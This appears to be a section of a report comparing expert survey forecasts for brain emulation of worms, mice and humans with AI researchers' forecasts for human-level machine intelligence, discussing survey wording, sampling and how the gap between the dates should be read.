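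The surveyed experts' dates are much later than the "decade or more" that the *State of Brain Emulation* overview suggests for a human brain, though the overview assumes a well-funded international effort. It is still early to judge the experts' dates. The fly simulations published since the survey began were not complete emulations, and even the date by which a worm emulation was given a 10% chance is still years away.

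Participants also disagreed about what an emulation would have to copy. 70.5% agreed that brains store long-term memories mainly in neural connections and their strengths rather than in molecular details. But a majority also thought that reading out a memory would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. The largest simulations use point neurons, which do not represent molecules.

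When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked experts how likely it is that someone could in theory decode some memories from a well-preserved dead brain, the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The experts disagree too much about which details matter to provide an agreed scale of fidelity. Their median probability that an animal's brain could in theory be emulated was 62% if scientists had recorded that animal's brain cells while it was alive, and 40% if the recordings came only from other members of its species.

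### The gap between the two sets of dates

AI Impacts collected its latest answers within a few months of the neuroscience survey, so the dates are reasonably comparable. It defines HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did, as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It invited 19,874 AI researchers, of whom about 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of those who did. Portfolio reports that they gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, which is 23 years before the neuroscientists' median date for emulating a mouse and 83 years before their median for emulating a human.

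If both groups are right, machines will outperform people at every task before anyone has emulated a mouse brain. In that case, slow progress on brain emulation would be no reason to think human-level machines were far away.

No single group gave both dates, however, and it is hard to believe both. Machines that did every task better than people would also do neuroscience better, so they should bring emulation forward. Emulation would take another 83 years only if it depended on something such machines could not speed up much, perhaps slow experiments on living brains. Alternatively, the neuroscientists may have expected human-level AI much later than the AI researchers did.

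The size of the gap also depends heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked in the same survey when machines could take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2098, which reduces the gap to 27 years. That answer is 56 years later than the first, although the two questions describe nearly the same achievement. In the 2023 survey, people who named a year for a given probability expected HLMI in 17 years, while those who gave a probability for a given year expected it in 34. This difference in format does not explain the gap, because the neuroscientists named years, the format that produced earlier dates for AI.

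Müller and Bostrom's median date is 2040, but the mean is 2081 because a few people gave very distant years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that surveys of AI researchers may include too many who are optimistic about their own field.

Expert opinion about AI can also change quickly. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, after moving only one year in the previous six. Experts who answered in December 2024 had not yet seen GPT-5 or GPT-6 Astra. The survey probably underrepresented researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

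The order in which human-level AI and human brain emulation will arrive is more certain than the number of years between them. Human-level AI is forecast first, whether it is defined as HLMI or as the automation of every occupation. The comparison with worm emulation is much less clear, because 2042 and 2045 are too close to tell apart. Experts may be wrong about all of these dates, but few seem to expect human-level AI to come only after human brain emulation.
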